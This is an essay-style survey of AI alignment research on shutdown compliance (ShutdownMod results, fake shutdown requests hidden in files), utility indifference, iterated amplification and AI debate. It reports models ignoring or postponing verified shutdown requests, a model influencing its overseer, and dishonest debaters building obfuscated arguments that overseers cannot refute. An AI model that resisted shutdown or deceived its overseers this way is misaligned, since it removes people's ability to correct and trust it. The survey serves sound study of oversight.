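This theory concerns agents with explicit goals, which language models don't obviously have, but the models' behaviour can be measured directly. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted shutdown requests into records of software tasks and gave seven models a tool to check that each request came from the trusted operator. Over 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply 0.8 percent of the time on one set of tasks, 3.6 percent on another, and 1.4 percent on recorded sessions with real developers. The highest single failure rate was 11.7 percent, for Qwen 3.8 27B. Some models kept working even after they had verified the request. Kimi K3 put off one shutdown because its work was "complete and unsubmitted".

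Without the checking tool, the models failed far more often in most cases. On the harder tasks, Qwen's failure rate rose to 47.5 percent and Fable 5's rose from zero to 23 percent. The team also hid fake shutdown requests in files that the models read while working. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which nearly always obeyed genuine requests, stopped for 26 of the 32 fakes, and Qwen stopped for none. In the 2015 model, the agent can always recognise a press of the shutdown button. Recognising one is a separate problem for software that reads text from many sources, and Biyani and colleagues have a reasonable engineering answer to it.

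Such low rates of refusal are good news about the simplest requirement, stopping when asked. They provide little evidence about the others, because a model that answers a single request has hardly any opportunity to prevent that request in advance. Thorstad makes a related point about an earlier experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, in which three leading models often kept working past a shutdown notice. Clearer instructions removed much of the resistance, so confusion may explain more of it than any drive to survive.

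### Whether the proposal grew harder

Within five years, the original correction had shown serious failures that remained unrepaired. Counterfactual reasoning deals with the problem of managing the news, at least in small models. The 2015 formula gives an agent no incentive to preserve its shutdown button, and the repairs meant to provide one either change the formula or give the agent different preferences.

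The number of assumptions has also grown, but they vary widely in strength. The assumption that operators sign their requests is mild. Assuming a stand-in event that a persuasive agent cannot influence is much stronger, and assuming a learned measure of deference that is accurate in every situation comes close to assuming an aligned system.

The scope of the problem has widened in some ways and narrowed in others. Armstrong's 2010 note asked only that an AI be indifferent to one event, and left humans in control of the explosives. *Corrigibility* asked the agent to maintain its own shutdown behaviour and pass it on to whatever it builds. Some of the apparent worsening therefore reflects a more demanding specification, which the RAND team would have adjusted for before counting an overrun. The positive results since then mostly hold in narrower settings, such as one-round games, grid worlds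 and universes without hostile forces.

Confidence is hard to measure here because neither Armstrong's note nor *Corrigibility* puts a number on the chance of success. Armstrong called his filter "conceptually simple" but urged great care with self-improving systems. In *Corrigibility* (2015), he and his co-authors described the problem as wide open and suspected that no simple combination of the two utility functions would solve it. In 2019, Holtman was more hopeful, within the limits he stated.

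Utility indifference proved harder than its first sketch suggested, mainly because its central step has a drawback that the sketch did not account for. Making the agent indifferent to whether its shutdown button is pressed also removes its interest in being ready for a press. This problem was already present in 2010. Researchers have probably made progress on the wider shutdown problem since 2015, because they now have a method they can use to train models and test the results, although the trained model still chose to influence its overseer about half the time.

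## Iterated amplification: building a strong overseer out of many weak steps

Utility indifference takes an agent's goal as given, faults included, and tries to keep the agent's shutdown button working. Iterated amplification is meant to produce a model with good goals in the first place, even for work that nobody can judge. Training normally requires someone to demonstrate a task or say which of two attempts is better. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives designing a transit system as an example of a task where people can't do either well. Developers could wait ten years to see how a design turned out. They could also reward something they can measure now, such as users' reported satisfaction, but a capable model might learn to raise the ratings by manipulating users. Iterated amplification builds the missing judgement from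 many small judgements that people can make.

### One question through two rounds

A person tries to answer a hard question with copies of the current model as assistants. The person writes an easier subquestion, a copy answers it, and they repeat this until the person can answer the original question. This stage is called amplification because the person and the copies together can do more than the model alone. In the next stage, distillation, developers train the model to produce the team's answer in one step. The process then repeats with copies of the improved model.

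Christiano and colleagues use the example of comparing two transit designs. The model might at first answer at random, so the person would have to work alone. It would then learn to copy answers that a person can find in a few minutes, such as what a similar line cost in another city.

In the first round, the person has to say which design would be cheaper. They ask copies of the model how much each would cost to build, how much to maintain, and how much disruption construction would cause. They then combine the answers, which includes deciding how to weigh costs today against costs in thirty years. Developers train the model on many such answers until it can compare costs in one step. Other questions in the same round teach it to compare how useful two designs are and look for risks.

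In the second round, the person has to decide which design is better overall. They ask about usefulness, cost and risks, and each answer is now about as good as one from a person with three assistants. The person again makes the value judgements, such as how much worse the service to one district may get in exchange for a lower price. After more training, the model answers the overall question by itself. Its answer approximates the work of 13 people (1 + 3 + 9), although no such group worked on it. After ten rounds with three subquestions each, the figure would be 88,573.

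Christiano calls the unlimited version of this team HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". In HCH, a person can consult copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, and so on. On the podcast AXRP, the researcher Beth Barnes explained it as one picture of a good answer, namely what a person would say with more time and resources. The trained model can reach the same answers without following this imaginary team's steps. This makes the model much faster, but it also means that the tree of subquestions doesn't show how it works.

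### What has to hold

Iterated amplification requires that people can get better answers from several copies of the model than from one. Christiano and colleagues thought this was a mild requirement, because dividing the work among copies doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies do 10 percent better than one, the model can still learn from their answers. They also expected copies of a model to be easier to coordinate than employees, since copies can work one after another and have no office politics.

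Errors must not build up as the work is divided. If each piece of work has a 1 percent chance of going wrong and a single mistake spoils the final answer, the answer is right about 88 percent of the time with 13 pieces, and almost never after ten rounds of splitting the work further. The people in the loop have to catch mistakes faster than new ones arise, perhaps by asking for the same thing in two different ways.

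Both halves of the loop must also preserve good intentions. The argument that they would resembles a proof by induction. A well-meaning person working with well-meaning assistants should make a well-meaning team, a model that imitates the team should share its intentions, and that model can then assist in the next round. Christiano liked this structure because each half looked easier than the whole problem, although he expected at least one half to contain almost all of the difficulty.

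The result also has to compete with ordinary training. If rewarding whatever is easy to measure produces a much better model, or an equally good one much more cheaply, some developer will probably train that way.

### A test where the splitting was perfect

Christiano and colleagues tried the loop on five algorithmic tasks. In one, the model saw a rule for shuffling 64 items and had to find where an item ended up after some number of shuffles. The question of where an item is after 40 shuffles splits into where it is after the first 20 and where an item in that position would be after 20 more. Other tasks included finding the length of the shortest route through a network and summing a function over many inputs. A short program split the questions in place of a person. A second model learned to imitate that program, so the team rarely had to run it.

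The loop learned all five tasks almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers, with about twice as much computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the splitting program, depending on the task, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. If this pattern held with people splitting the questions, developers could train a model to answer them using a small amount of expert time.

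The experiment also included simple error correction. To find the shortest route, the program took the model's suggestion for the first step, compared it with an alternative, and kept whichever seemed to lead closer to the goal. A poor early answer could therefore improve in later rounds.

These results are good evidence that training can be stable when a model learns from a team containing copies of itself and nobody supplies the right answers to the hard questions. They provide little evidence about the other requirements, because the program had a correct way to split every question and the simplest questions received true answers automatically. Christiano and colleagues wrote that the experiments provide no evidence about whether people can split interesting real tasks.

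### Tests with people who each see a part

The research organisation Ought set out to study this missing piece. It used the term "factored cognition" for the idea that people can solve a complex problem by breaking it into parts that someone could solve without knowing what the whole is about.

In late 2018, 103 programmers tried to solve mathematical programming puzzles in relay. Each worked for ten minutes and then passed notes and code to someone who had not seen the problem. The players started 40 problems and solved four (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020, *Solving Math Problems by Relay*). One problem passed through 41 people without success, probably because of a single faulty line of code that nobody found in their ten minutes. Some players spent their whole turn reading what others had written. Players made the most progress when a predecessor had left a clear step, such as writing a fast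 test for prime numbers, that they could carry out without understanding the rest.

Four out of 40 is weaker evidence against amplification than it may seem, because the players put in only 48 hours altogether, or 72 minutes per problem. One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem, so many of the problems received little more time than a single person would have needed. The players were also new to the format, and Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that relay was probably less efficient for inexperienced players. A relay is also a poor imitation of amplification, because it passes one growing document down a line, while amplification splits a question into branches.

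A later experiment by Ought (2020) was closer to the proposal. An expert read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with smaller claims and backed those with short quotations, while a second expert picked quotations to rebut them. Judges who had not read the review each saw one step and estimated how likely it was to hold. A claim counted as true only if every step passed. The table gives the results for 49 claims, after the team had tuned the pass mark and the method of combining judges' estimates for each depth.

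| What the judges could see | Accuracy | Share of accepted claims that were true | Share of true claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 55% | 100% | 8% |
| The claim with quotations | 65% | 82% | 36% |
| One step of a two-level argument | 69% | 91% | 42% |

Seeing evidence helped, but Ought could not show that the second level added anything. With other reasonable settings, accuracy for the two-level arguments fell to 59 or 55 percent. Judges disagreed widely about the same step and tended to believe whatever they read.

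The mistakes are more informative than the averages. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. The supporting quotations referred to the characters as "kids" and "brats", while the evidence that they were adults was scattered through the review, so no short quotation could rebut the claim. In other cases, a true claim failed because two paragraphs of description conveyed an opinion that no single sentence stated. Larger trees might have fixed this, as Ought hoped, but the meaning was already too spread out for any one part to convey it when the task was only to judge claims about a single page.

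### Summaries of whole books

OpenAI ran the largest early test. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) had a version of GPT-3 summarise a novel in short sections, then summarise the summaries, and so on until one was left. People wrote example summaries for single steps and compared pairs of the model's attempts, and the team trained the model on both. The labellers could judge a later summary by reading the summaries it was based on. Collecting the same data from people who had read the whole book would have cost more than 50 times as much per example.

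The method produced believable summaries of books hundreds of thousands of words long, and about 5 percent of them matched human-written ones in quality. Many summaries left out important details or missed the wider context. Wu and colleagues also saw errors accumulate in practice. At each higher stage, the model had to work from its own summaries, which differed from the ones it had trained on. They found that better training on the lowest stage improved the stage above it.

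This remains the best demonstration that people can supervise a long task in pieces. It was a favourable case, though, because a book is already divided into passages and every step is the same kind of job. A fixed rule split the text, so nobody had to find a good way to divide the problem. Current models can read a whole book at once, so there is no longer a practical reason to divide it, although a labeller still can't check the result without reading a great deal.

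In a smaller experiment, EleutherAI, a group of open-source researchers, found that GPT-3 did much better at arithmetic when someone split the calculation into steps. Arithmetic, too, is a task that people already know how to split up.

### Whether hard problems split

In 2022 John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, attacked the assumption behind all of these tests. He compared HCH to an endless bureaucracy and argued that large organisations are bad at hard problems even though most of their staff mean well. He thought anyone with experience of organisations should have expected the relay results. Many tasks can be split, as assembly lines show, but amplification has to split every problem that matters, along with all of its subproblems. One that can't be split could block the rest.

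He also described how a tree of honest people could go wrong. Someone far down the tree decides that the person at the top urgently needs to hear something, and sends that up instead of an answer. If the message is persuasive, the next person passes it on. An enormous tree would produce many such messages, and the ones that reached the top would be those that people were most likely to repeat, whether or not they were true.

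An engineer in the discussion gave a more ordinary example. He wrote that ten people can design a better device than one person can, but they have to explain things to each other constantly, because the best solution to a problem with the device's laser may be a different algorithm. He said that replacing them with 100 people who each spend a tenth of the time would wreck the project.

The researchers Wei Dai and Rohin Shah answered that the comparison with organisations leaves out important differences. Dai pointed out that economists attribute most of the inefficiency of organisations to conflicts of interest, which copies of one well-meaning model wouldn't have. Wentworth replied that he had worked at startups of about 20 people where hardly anyone was seeking personal advantage, and coordination was still a problem.

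Shah's argument about procedures was harder to dismiss. A company has to teach its working methods to each employee, so elaborate methods are expensive. Developers who use one model in every position can work out a very elaborate method once and have every copy follow it. Wentworth accepted this, but said such methods should then be central to the proposal and people should test them now. Shah had also predicted before the relay that it would go badly. He thought one of the harder puzzles would take the relay more than 50 times as long as it would take him alone, and he didn't count this against amplification.

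Shah's reply shows that the experiments with people can't settle the question, because none of them gave a team months to develop a method. But it doesn't show that a good enough method exists. The film reviews suggest that, for some questions, such a method would have to pass so much context between the parts that the question would hardly be split at all.

### Good parts and bad wholes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), doubted that the whole would inherit the good intentions of its parts, even if problems could be split up. Christiano was then offering a prize for criticisms of the approach, and Yudkowsky published his objections with Christiano's replies between the paragraphs.

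He imagined people who each work for one day, start it knowing only arithmetic, and can learn algebra by the evening. He asked whether a long chain of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that requires calculus and has no everyday analogy. If they did, he argued, they would probably be following the steps of a larger procedure that none of them understood, much as someone can follow rules for manipulating Chinese characters without knowing Chinese. Their kindness would then not matter, because no one in the chain could tell whether the result served a good or bad purpose.

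Christiano agreed that well-meaning people can jointly carry out a harmful search, and that amplification fails if they do. He answered that harmful goals come from processes that select strongly for some result, so he planned to start with agents free of such processes, combine them in ways that add none, and repeat. He thought his underlying disagreement with Yudkowsky was about whether thinking can be split up, and proposed finding simple tasks on which their predictions differed.

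Yudkowsky found imitation more promising. Ordinary training can reward a program for solving a Rubik's cube, but it is much harder to reward it for solving the cube without also doing something else, such as secretly sending radio signals through the computer's memory. An exact imitation of a decent person would avoid this problem because it would have that person's properties and no others. But imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. For example, it would be harder to build a Go program that scholars could not tell from a particular old master than one that could beat him. A system able to imitate people exactly would therefore have to be dangerously capable before anyone had aligned it. A rougher imitation that fools observers could have any fault they can't see.

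Christiano accepted that too, and said he was relying on solving two further problems rather than on exact imitation. The first, informed oversight, is giving the stronger team enough insight into a model's workings to notice when an action has a harmful purpose. The second, reliability, is finding the rare situations in which a model would behave disastrously, or showing that there are none. He called both hard, and wrote that he would be largely convinced his approach was doomed if either proved impossible.

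An earlier idea for reliability, which had already failed, was to train perhaps a million predictors in the hope that at least one would be honest, and to check them against real people wherever they disagreed. Yudkowsky objected that this would take a million times the resources, and estimated that the checks might need millions of days of human work. Christiano thought far fewer checks could suffice, but he agreed that the method needed too many resources, since he considered even a tenfold slowdown almost certainly fatal. He had also become pessimistic about the method for other reasons.

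The exchange did not refute the amplification loop, but it made the loop look like a smaller part of the solution. In 2018 a reader could already see that the proposal needed working amplification, informed oversight and reliability, and that nobody had a method for the last two. Christiano disputed how hard these problems were and argued that every rival approach would face them too. Yudkowsky didn't believe the scheme could work as it stood, but he recommended giving Christiano as much money as Christiano could use.

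### Translating a language the overseer does not know

Amplification has a limit even when the loop is reliable and every participant has perfect intentions. Translation is the standard example. Suppose a network has read billions of words in a language the overseer doesn't speak, and has learned a great deal about what the words mean in order to predict how sentences continue, which it now does very well. The overseer, working with English-speaking assistants, tries to translate a sentence by amplification. They can split the task into questions about what each word means and how the grammar works, but further splitting never produces a question that an English speaker can answer from what they know.

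The team could do linguistics from scratch, with assistants searching the texts, proposing meanings and testing them, and an unlimited HCH might succeed. Training a network directly on the texts would take far less work. The network's skill consists of a huge number of small associations, learned because they improved predictions across the data, and nobody could justify most of them step by step. On AXRP, Barnes described the same limit for debate. If a model's argument relies on a rule of thumb having worked on all its training data, a judge can't check this without going through the data.

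If developers train the network on the texts first and then ask it to translate, the overseer can't grade the translations. If the developers reward translations that sound right, the network can learn to write fluent, plausible English, whether or not it is accurate.

In 2020 Christiano described a general form of the problem, which he called inaccessible information. He counted a fact as accessible if people can check it themselves, or if a model trained on things they can check would also report it correctly. For example, training a model to forecast tomorrow may make it accurate about next month, though he wasn't sure of this. Everything else is inaccessible. What Alice will say is accessible, but what she is thinking may not be, even if the model predicts her words by representing her thoughts. Similarly, the figure on a bank statement is accessible, but the amount its owner could actually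 spend may not be.

Alex Flint's *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* illustrates this with a world that has machine learning but no Newtonian mechanics. Astronomers train a network on a few hundred days of planetary positions, and it predicts the planets' movements accurately, but they still lack a theory of motion that they could understand and apply elsewhere.

Inaccessible facts matter because some of them determine who prospers. Christiano imagined a company that runs entirely on quick experiments with easily measured results. It would erode everything it couldn't measure, including customers' goodwill and the quality of its code. People who could use AI only for accessible questions would be in a similar position, and they would be competing with AI systems that used all the information they had to pursue some simpler goal.

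Asking the model directly doesn't solve the problem either. A model might answer "Is Alice happy?" by translating its picture of her mind into words, or by working out which answer the trainer would like best. A capable model that used the second method would do at least as well in training, and it may be simpler, because it needs no machinery for turning its knowledge into explanations.

Christiano concluded that amplification would eventually run into knowledge that no tree of people produces, so the trained model would never receive it. He no longer found it very plausible that amplification or debate alone could be a complete solution. But in the same essay he called iterated amplification by far the best concrete strategy available, and when a reader asked whether he had become more pessimistic, he said he had not. He described the essay as an attempt to identify the hard cases, which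 he expected to be hard for other approaches too.

### Imitative generalisation

His first attempt at a repair, from the same year, was a scheme he called "learning the prior". It later became known as imitative generalisation. It has people learn from the data indirectly, by way of notes that they can understand. For the unknown language, the notes would be a dictionary and a grammar. Training searches for the notes z with the highest score:

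score(z) = log P(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z)

Here each xᵢ is the beginning of a foreign text and yᵢ is its continuation. P(z) is how plausible a person finds the notes z before looking at any data, and P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z) is the probability that a person using the notes would assign to the right continuation. Together, the two terms favor notes that make sense and fit the texts. Once the search has found good notes, people use them to translate new sentences.

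This is meant to prevent the fluent but false translation. A network trained only to get its overseer's approval can apply one rule where people check and another where they don't. Such a rule would have to appear in the notes, for instance as an entry saying that a word means "river" except when nobody is checking. A person would find that entry absurd, so P(z) would be tiny. In effect, the scheme replaces the network's way of generalising to new cases with a person's.

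The notes for any serious task would be far too long for a person to read. A network would have to store them, and people would need amplification or debate to judge whether they were plausible and what they implied. Christiano wrote in 2021 that HCH therefore bounded the method's abilities in basically the same way as it bounded the original loop's.

Imitative generalisation also assumes that notes a person can use will predict about as well as an ordinary network does. If the network has learned patterns that match no human concept, even the best readable notes will leave them out, and the resulting translator will be worse than one a less careful developer would get from the same data. Christiano said that the method did not handle every case, at least without a lot more difficult work, and that he and his colleagues were now concentrating on the cases where it failed.

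### Questions the model cannot answer

The early argument for amplification implied that the tree could grow without limit, since each round adds another level. But the trained model has to answer the subquestions in one step, and some will be too hard for it. For example, a person forecasting how many people will use a new transit line might sensibly ask where the city's employers will be in twenty years. The model's answer looks reasonable, but the person can't tell whether it reflects knowledge or a guess, and splitting the question again may only produce more questions of the same kind.

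So two trees can look equally good from the top even though one contains only questions the model can answer and the other depends on a question it can't. Telling them apart may require unpacking the whole tree, which distillation was supposed to avoid. Researchers studying debate had found a similar problem, the obfuscated argument, in which neither debater can locate the faulty step in a long argument for a false conclusion. By 2021 Christiano thought that trees could still be arbitrarily large compared with the overseer, but that the model's ability limited their size.

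This substantially narrows the proposal's scope. The original loop could in principle answer anything a vast team of people could work out. The later version helps people use what a model can already do, provided the model's knowledge comes in steps they can follow.

### Refuted and set aside

Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center. At the end of that year, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) took up the question that translation had raised. Its example is a model that predicts what cameras will show and may contain information that someone has tampered with them. Ought moved from teams of people to language models. By 2022 it was splitting up questions about the quality of evidence in medical trials and having models answer the parts. Its research assistant, Elicit, became a separate company in 2023.

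Parts of the approach also continued under other names. In recursive reward modelling, a related proposal from 2018, people use AI assistants to judge the results of a model's actions. The model can then act on intuitions that nobody could explain, which partly avoids the translation problem. Christiano objected that a group of weaker systems must then keep a stronger one under control, and that a harmful plan might look fine in advance. He thought this could work in practice for a long time, but it didn't meet the worst-case standard he used in his own research.

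A newer line of work studies how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. In *EnsemW2S*, Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained several weak models on data that people could label, then combined their outputs, one fragment of text at a time, into training data for a stronger model. The stronger model improved on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of data. Like amplification, the method relies on the idea that a group can supervise better than one of its members. But the group doesn't split a question into parts, so the method's success isn't evidence for or against factored cognition.

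The most ambitious claims were refuted by argument, without experiments. Christiano accepted that exact imitation was unrealistic, that a huge collection of predictors would require too many resources, that a tree of human judgements would never produce some knowledge, and that the model's ability limits what the tree can do. None of these problems has a known fix that keeps the original scope.

Factored cognition was never refuted. Ought stopped its experiments with people before anyone had tried a practised team, a deep tree or a well-developed method. The positive results, however, all come from tasks with an obvious way to split them. On the algorithmic tasks, the basic loop worked as Christiano and colleagues said it would, and splitting a long job to make it easier to supervise worked fairly well for books. A developer who wanted help checking long pieces of work could reasonably use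 either method.

Christiano's statements are the best evidence on why the record got worse. He said in 2018 that the difficulties Yudkowsky raised were legitimate, and in 2020 that a new difficulty had not changed his overall outlook. Both statements are consistent with his having looked for failures and expected to find them. However, amplification stopped being his main work soon afterwards, which counts against that reading. He never gave a probability that amplification would succeed as a complete solution, so we can't tell how far his expectations fell.

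## Debate: from a theorem to an argument nobody can refute

Debate relies on a tree of subquestions much like the one in iterated amplification, but two competing models choose a single branch to follow. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) wrote that they found the idea while trying to understand amplification better. They started from the observation that someone who can't tell whether an answer is right may still recognise a mistake in it once someone points it out. The criticism may also be mistaken, and so may the reply, so the exchange has to continue until it reaches a point the person can judge.

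### The game

Two copies of a model are given a question, and each gives an answer. They may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a wrong one. They take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which copy gave the most useful true information. Training repeats this zero-sum game many times, much as Go programs improved by playing against themselves. A separate model can learn to predict the judge's decisions, so people don't have to read every debate. After training, developers can ask the model for an answer without running a debate.

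In one of the paper's examples, the question is where to go on holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If the first has no answer, Bali wins. The first debater also loses if it switches to Hawaii halfway through, since Bali has already beaten Alaska. The debaters never compare the beaches, the prices or the weather month by month, because each raises only the point most likely to decide the matter. A short debate might therefore settle a question whose full justification would be very long.

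Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues said only experiments could show whether this holds in a given setting. They also hoped training would get close to the best possible play and produce models about as capable as those trained without safety measures.

### What a judge with little time can decide

The theoretical support for debate comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by how the resources needed to solve them grow with the length of the question. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of that length, such as the square or the cube. Theorists use this as a rough definition of "feasible". The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP contains those for which an algorithm can check a proof of a "yes" in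 polynomial time, as one can check a completed sudoku. PSPACE contains those that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is working out who wins a board game with a limited number of moves if both sides play perfectly. Theorists believe each class is much larger than the one before.

Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, H. A judge who answers alone can decide problems in P, and one who checks a single model's proof can decide problems in NP. In a debate, the first player wins if it has a statement that leaves a winning continuation against every possible reply. In symbols, the answer to question q is "yes" if:

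∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

Here ∃ means "there is a statement by the first debater" and ∀ means "for every statement by the second debater". By a standard theorem, every problem in PSPACE can be written in this form with only polynomially many turns. So if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with little time can decide any of these problems.

Suppose, for example, that a debater claims there are 169 primes up to 1,000, when there are 168. The opponent asks for separate counts for the two halves of the range. The true counts are 95 and 73, so the first debater has to misstate at least one of them to reach 169. The opponent picks a half with a false count, the first debater splits that half again, and after about ten rounds they disagree only about whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to add the counts and test that number. For a range containing 2¹⁰⁰ numbers,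 the procedure takes about 100 rounds.

However, the opponent has to know which half is false every time, which takes an enormous amount of work for large ranges. The theorem handles this by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues acknowledged this, calling the result an analogy and saying they did not expect real models to solve everything in PSPACE. They wanted to show that a weak judge need not limit what training can reward. But Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras later pointed out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) that the assumption leaves open whether real models could play this way, and whether a liar gains an advantage when both sides have limited computing power.

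### Six pixels of a digit

The 2018 paper also tested a version of the game without words. A small neural network acted as the judge and had to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. With random pixels, it was right 59.4 percent of the time. In the debate, two players who could see the whole image each named a digit, one truthfully and one falsely, and then took turns revealing pixels. The truthful player won for 88.9 percent of the images, even though a loss to any of the nine possible lies counted as a defeat. With four pixels, the judge was right 48.2 percent of the time when they were random, and the truthful player won the debate for 85.2 percent of the images.

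The liar had to name a digit in advance and stick to it. When it could switch digits during the game, the six-pixel figure fell to 74.4 percent. The players chose their moves by searching ahead with full access to the judge, so they came fairly close to the perfect play that the theorem assumes. Their moves also could not be false, because a revealed pixel is always genuine. The experiment therefore shows that competition can help a judge who sees only a little of the evidence, but it provides little information about arguments in words.

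Irving and colleagues listed many reasons why debates in words might fail. For example, people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, and a judge might have to decide whether a step in a long proof is valid without knowing what most of the terms mean. They thought researchers could have people play all the roles and learn a lot about this before suitable models existed.

### Physics questions with human debaters

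Barnes, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI tested debate with human participants in the second half of 2019 and described the work in *Writeup*. People who knew physics stood in for advanced models, and people who knew less acted as judges. One debater argued honestly for the right answer, and the other had to defend a wrong one. If a layperson's verdict could not make honesty worthwhile for a human expert, it probably would not do so for a model that knew more than any expert.

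The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but little mathematics. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the reader has to say whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts. (It stays the same.) At first the debaters wrote whatever they liked in statements of up to 350 characters, and the team planned to show the transcripts to many online workers and compare their accuracy with two baselines. The workers rushed, so the team switched to clever, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate, but these debates were unreliable too.

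The team then stopped collecting statistics and set a demanding target. Judges should choose the right answer more than 90 percent of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. The team would run debates, find out how the dishonest side was winning, change the rules to prevent it, and start again.

### The faults they repaired

The first problem was evasion. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them, or answered with another question, and judges lost track of which objections were still open. The team responded with a fixed structure. In each round, both sides support their position with a few short claims and object to the other side's claims. The next round is about one disputed claim, and whoever wins the final round wins the debate. Both sides also write at the same time, because a dishonest debater who went first could frame the problem misleadingly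 and leave the honest one struggling to escape that framing.

This structure let the dishonest debater make several claims that were each true but together gave a false impression, so the honest debater had no single false claim to attack. The team therefore added a standing question to every round, about which answer is better given everything both sides have claimed, and an honest debater can choose to argue about that. They also had judges pick the better of two answers instead of deciding whether a claim was true, since some claims, such as "the king of France is bald", have no clear truth value. In her interview with Filan (2021) on AXRP, Beth Barnes noted that, as a side effect, this change can turn a debate about facts into one about ethics, because which answer is better depends on what the judge will use it for.

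The rules must also settle which debater chooses the claim for the next round. If this is decided at random, the dishonest debater can return to the same question whenever it is selected, and the debate never reaches anything the judge can check. Under the revised rules, a debater gives up a small part of its score to choose. An honest debater who knows where the error is regains those points by exposing it, while a dishonest one loses points each time without finding an error.

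Probabilities caused trouble because a model trained to win debates as often as possible would learn to exaggerate them. Suppose a claim is 98 percent likely to be true. The honest debater says so, and the dishonest one says 99.99 percent. The exaggerated figure looks better whenever the claim turns out to be true, which is 98 percent of the time. The team therefore scored each forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. Exaggerating then gains about 0.02 points 98 percent of the time and loses about 5.3 points the other 2 percent, for an average loss of roughly 0.09 points. The team also had debaters state each probability on the assumption that the opponent's earlier claims were true, which lets an honest debater say that either of two claims might be right but not both.

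### Cross-examination

Ambiguity was the hardest of the problems they fixed, and the new structure's short claims had made it worse. In one debate about an iceberg with air inside, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills over the edge. "The iceberg" could mean the ice and the air together or the ice alone. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but this doesn't make the water spill. An increase in the displacement of the ice and air together would make it spill, but no such increase occurs. Whichever step the honest debater attacked, the dishonest one could choose the meaning that made it true.

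Cross-examination prevents this. The system saves a copy of a debater at the moment it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy isn't told which step is under attack, so it can't adapt its answer. If it consistently answers that the statement meant the ice alone, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it consistently answers that the statement meant the ice and the air, the honest debater attacks the claim that displacement increases. If its answers vary, the honest debater asks several times and shows the judge the contradiction.

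Cross-examination also extended the theorem. Without it, debate cannot go beyond PSPACE, because everything in dispute has to fit into a transcript that the judge can read. If the argument is about a computation with a huge memory, a liar can describe the contents vaguely and fill in details later to suit the moment. Saved copies make the liar commit to every detail in advance, so the debaters can argue about an enormous object that nobody ever writes down. The team proved that debate with cross-examination reaches NEXP, the class of problems where someone can check a "yes" answer in exponential time, given an exponentially long proof. Within two years of publication, a repair to a practical fault had let debate handle harder problems than originally claimed, which doesn't fit the view that proposals only get worse.

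The improvement brought new difficulties. The proof works only if the honest debater knows how the other's copies will answer, so Barnes suggested letting the two models share their internal activations. Barnes and colleagues also thought that the resulting game might have no equilibrium, which could make training unstable. A debater does best by being unpredictable to its opponent, which is a copy of itself, while still agreeing with its own saved copies. People can't be copied, so for human debaters the team settled for agreeing to go back and replay a debate after a surprising answer.

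### An error that neither side can find

One problem remained, which the team first called the long computation problem. Barnes found it while debating both sides of a question about water squirting from two pipes. She believed that, without friction, the water had to travel equally far from both, or someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But an argument from Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, seemed to show that one pipe would squirt farther. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not find the faulty step. A judge might find the perpetual motion argument more convincing overall, but the game was supposed to spare judges from weighing two whole arguments.

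In August 2020, Barnes invited people who were good at physics and deception to play the dishonest side, in *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*. She wrote that the team thought an honest debater with some practice should win. Four months later, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that dishonest debaters could often build obfuscated arguments, which contain a fatal error that neither side can find. They wrote that they had no fix. Irving and others had raised the general possibility of such arguments years earlier.

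Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. The debaters have to say whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater says yes and offers a quick test that shows factors exist without finding them, along with a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that there is no prime factor below X and that there is none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but reliably telling which would let the honest debater factor the number, which neither debater can do. Further rounds split the range into smaller and smaller pieces. A piece chosen at random almost certainly contains no factor, so the dishonest debater's final claim is almost always true.

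Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat debate in practice. A judge could learn that checking the proof of the test is much easier than factoring, so a failure to find a mistake in the proof is stronger evidence than a failure to find a factor. Their second example gives the judge no such clue.

Suppose F is false and the dishonest debater wants to defend it. They pick an unrelated statement A that neither side can settle and that is about as likely to be true as false. They then claim both "A" and "if A, then F". In logic, an "if … then" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Since F is false, "if A, then F" is false exactly when A is true. So exactly one of the two claims is false, and neither debater knows which.

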